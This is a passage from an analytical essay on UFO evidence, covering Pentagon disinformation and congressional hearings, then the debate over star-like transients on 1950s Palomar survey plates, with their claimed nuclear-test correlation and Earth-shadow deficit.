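An official denial is weak evidence on its own, because the government would probably deny having alien craft whether or not it had any. AARO's account of how the stories spread is more useful, since other people can check who heard what from whom. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* reported in 2025 that the account had left out the Pentagon's own role in sometimes deliberately spreading false UFO stories. This gives some support to Hanson's idea of organised hoaxes, though not on the worldwide scale he had in mind. It also means that an honest officer with a good record may be repeating a story the military planted.

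CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026) describes another batch of government files, published on 18 September. AARO's second historical report is still missing, and Laslo (2026), in *AARO public UFO reporting tool "should go live soon"*, reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand is demanding an explanation. Laslo (2026), in *Comer wants another public UFO hearing before January*, reports that James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, wants to hold the hearing, but quotes Representative Eric Burlison as saying that witnesses had "declined". We can infer little from their refusal, since people have reasons to avoid testifying in public whether they know real secrets or only rumours.

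### Flashes on old photographs

The most discussed new evidence comes from old photographs rather than witnesses. In the 1950s the Palomar Observatory in California photographed the sky on glass plates, mostly before the first artificial satellite went up in 1957. Some plates show star-like points that are missing from earlier and later pictures. *Exploring nine simultaneously occurring transients on April 12th 1950*, a paper from 2021, describes nine such points in one small area of a plate. It suggests that something might have contaminated the plate or, if not, that the points might be sunlight flashing off objects in high orbit.

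One paper published in October 2025 identified 83 possible groups of three or more flashes in a line, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's VUMC News. Another from that month, *Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey (POSS-I)* (Bruehl and Villarroel, 2025), compared the flashes with records for 2,718 days and found that they were 45% more likely within a day of a nuclear weapons test. Scientific American reports that the paper also claimed an 8.5% increase in flashes on days when people reported UFOs.

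*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that critics attributed the link with nuclear tests almost entirely to the telescope's schedule. If half of all observing nights produced a flash, and astronomers happened to observe on 60% of days near a test but only 40% of other days, flashes would appear on 30% of days near tests and 20% of other days, even if the tests had no effect. When the critics accounted for which days the telescope was working, the link was no longer significant. They also said that the data included ordinary stars, scanning errors and flaws in the plates.

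The strongest argument that the flashes on the plates were real objects is that fewer of them than expected appear in the Earth's shadow. A shiny object in orbit stops reflecting sunlight when it enters the shadow, but a flaw in a plate can appear anywhere. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) reports 0.46% of 107,875 flashes in the shadow, compared with the 0.78% expected from the survey's coverage. The paper uses the same catalogue as the work it replicates, so it checks the calculation but adds no new observations.

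When the critics used a more carefully checked set of flashes, they found no deficit in the Earth's shadow. *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026) objects that this set, with only 4,866 flashes, was too small for the test. This is a good point, because an effect 7.6 times the size of the random variation in the full catalogue would shrink to about 1.6 times in the smaller set, which is easy to miss. The response also maintains that plate flaws could never follow the Earth's shadow, but each plate covers one part of the sky at one time, so the plates that caught the shadow may have had fewer flaws.

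Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, studied flashes similar to the Palomar ones on plates from telescopes that distort starlight away from the centre of the view. The flashes had the same distortion, which a scratch or speck of dust would not naturally have, so they were probably real light. This makes real light more plausible at Palomar too, though Busko says the result doesn't show where the light came from. *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (2026) still leaves open whether individual points are real flashes or flaws in the plate.

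If researchers confirmed that shiny artificial objects were orbiting the Earth in 1950, Hanson's prior would look much too low. That would still not establish whether any witness on the ground had seen one. An 8.5% increase in flashes, even if real, is far too small to show whether a particular person who reported a UFO that day saw anything unusual.
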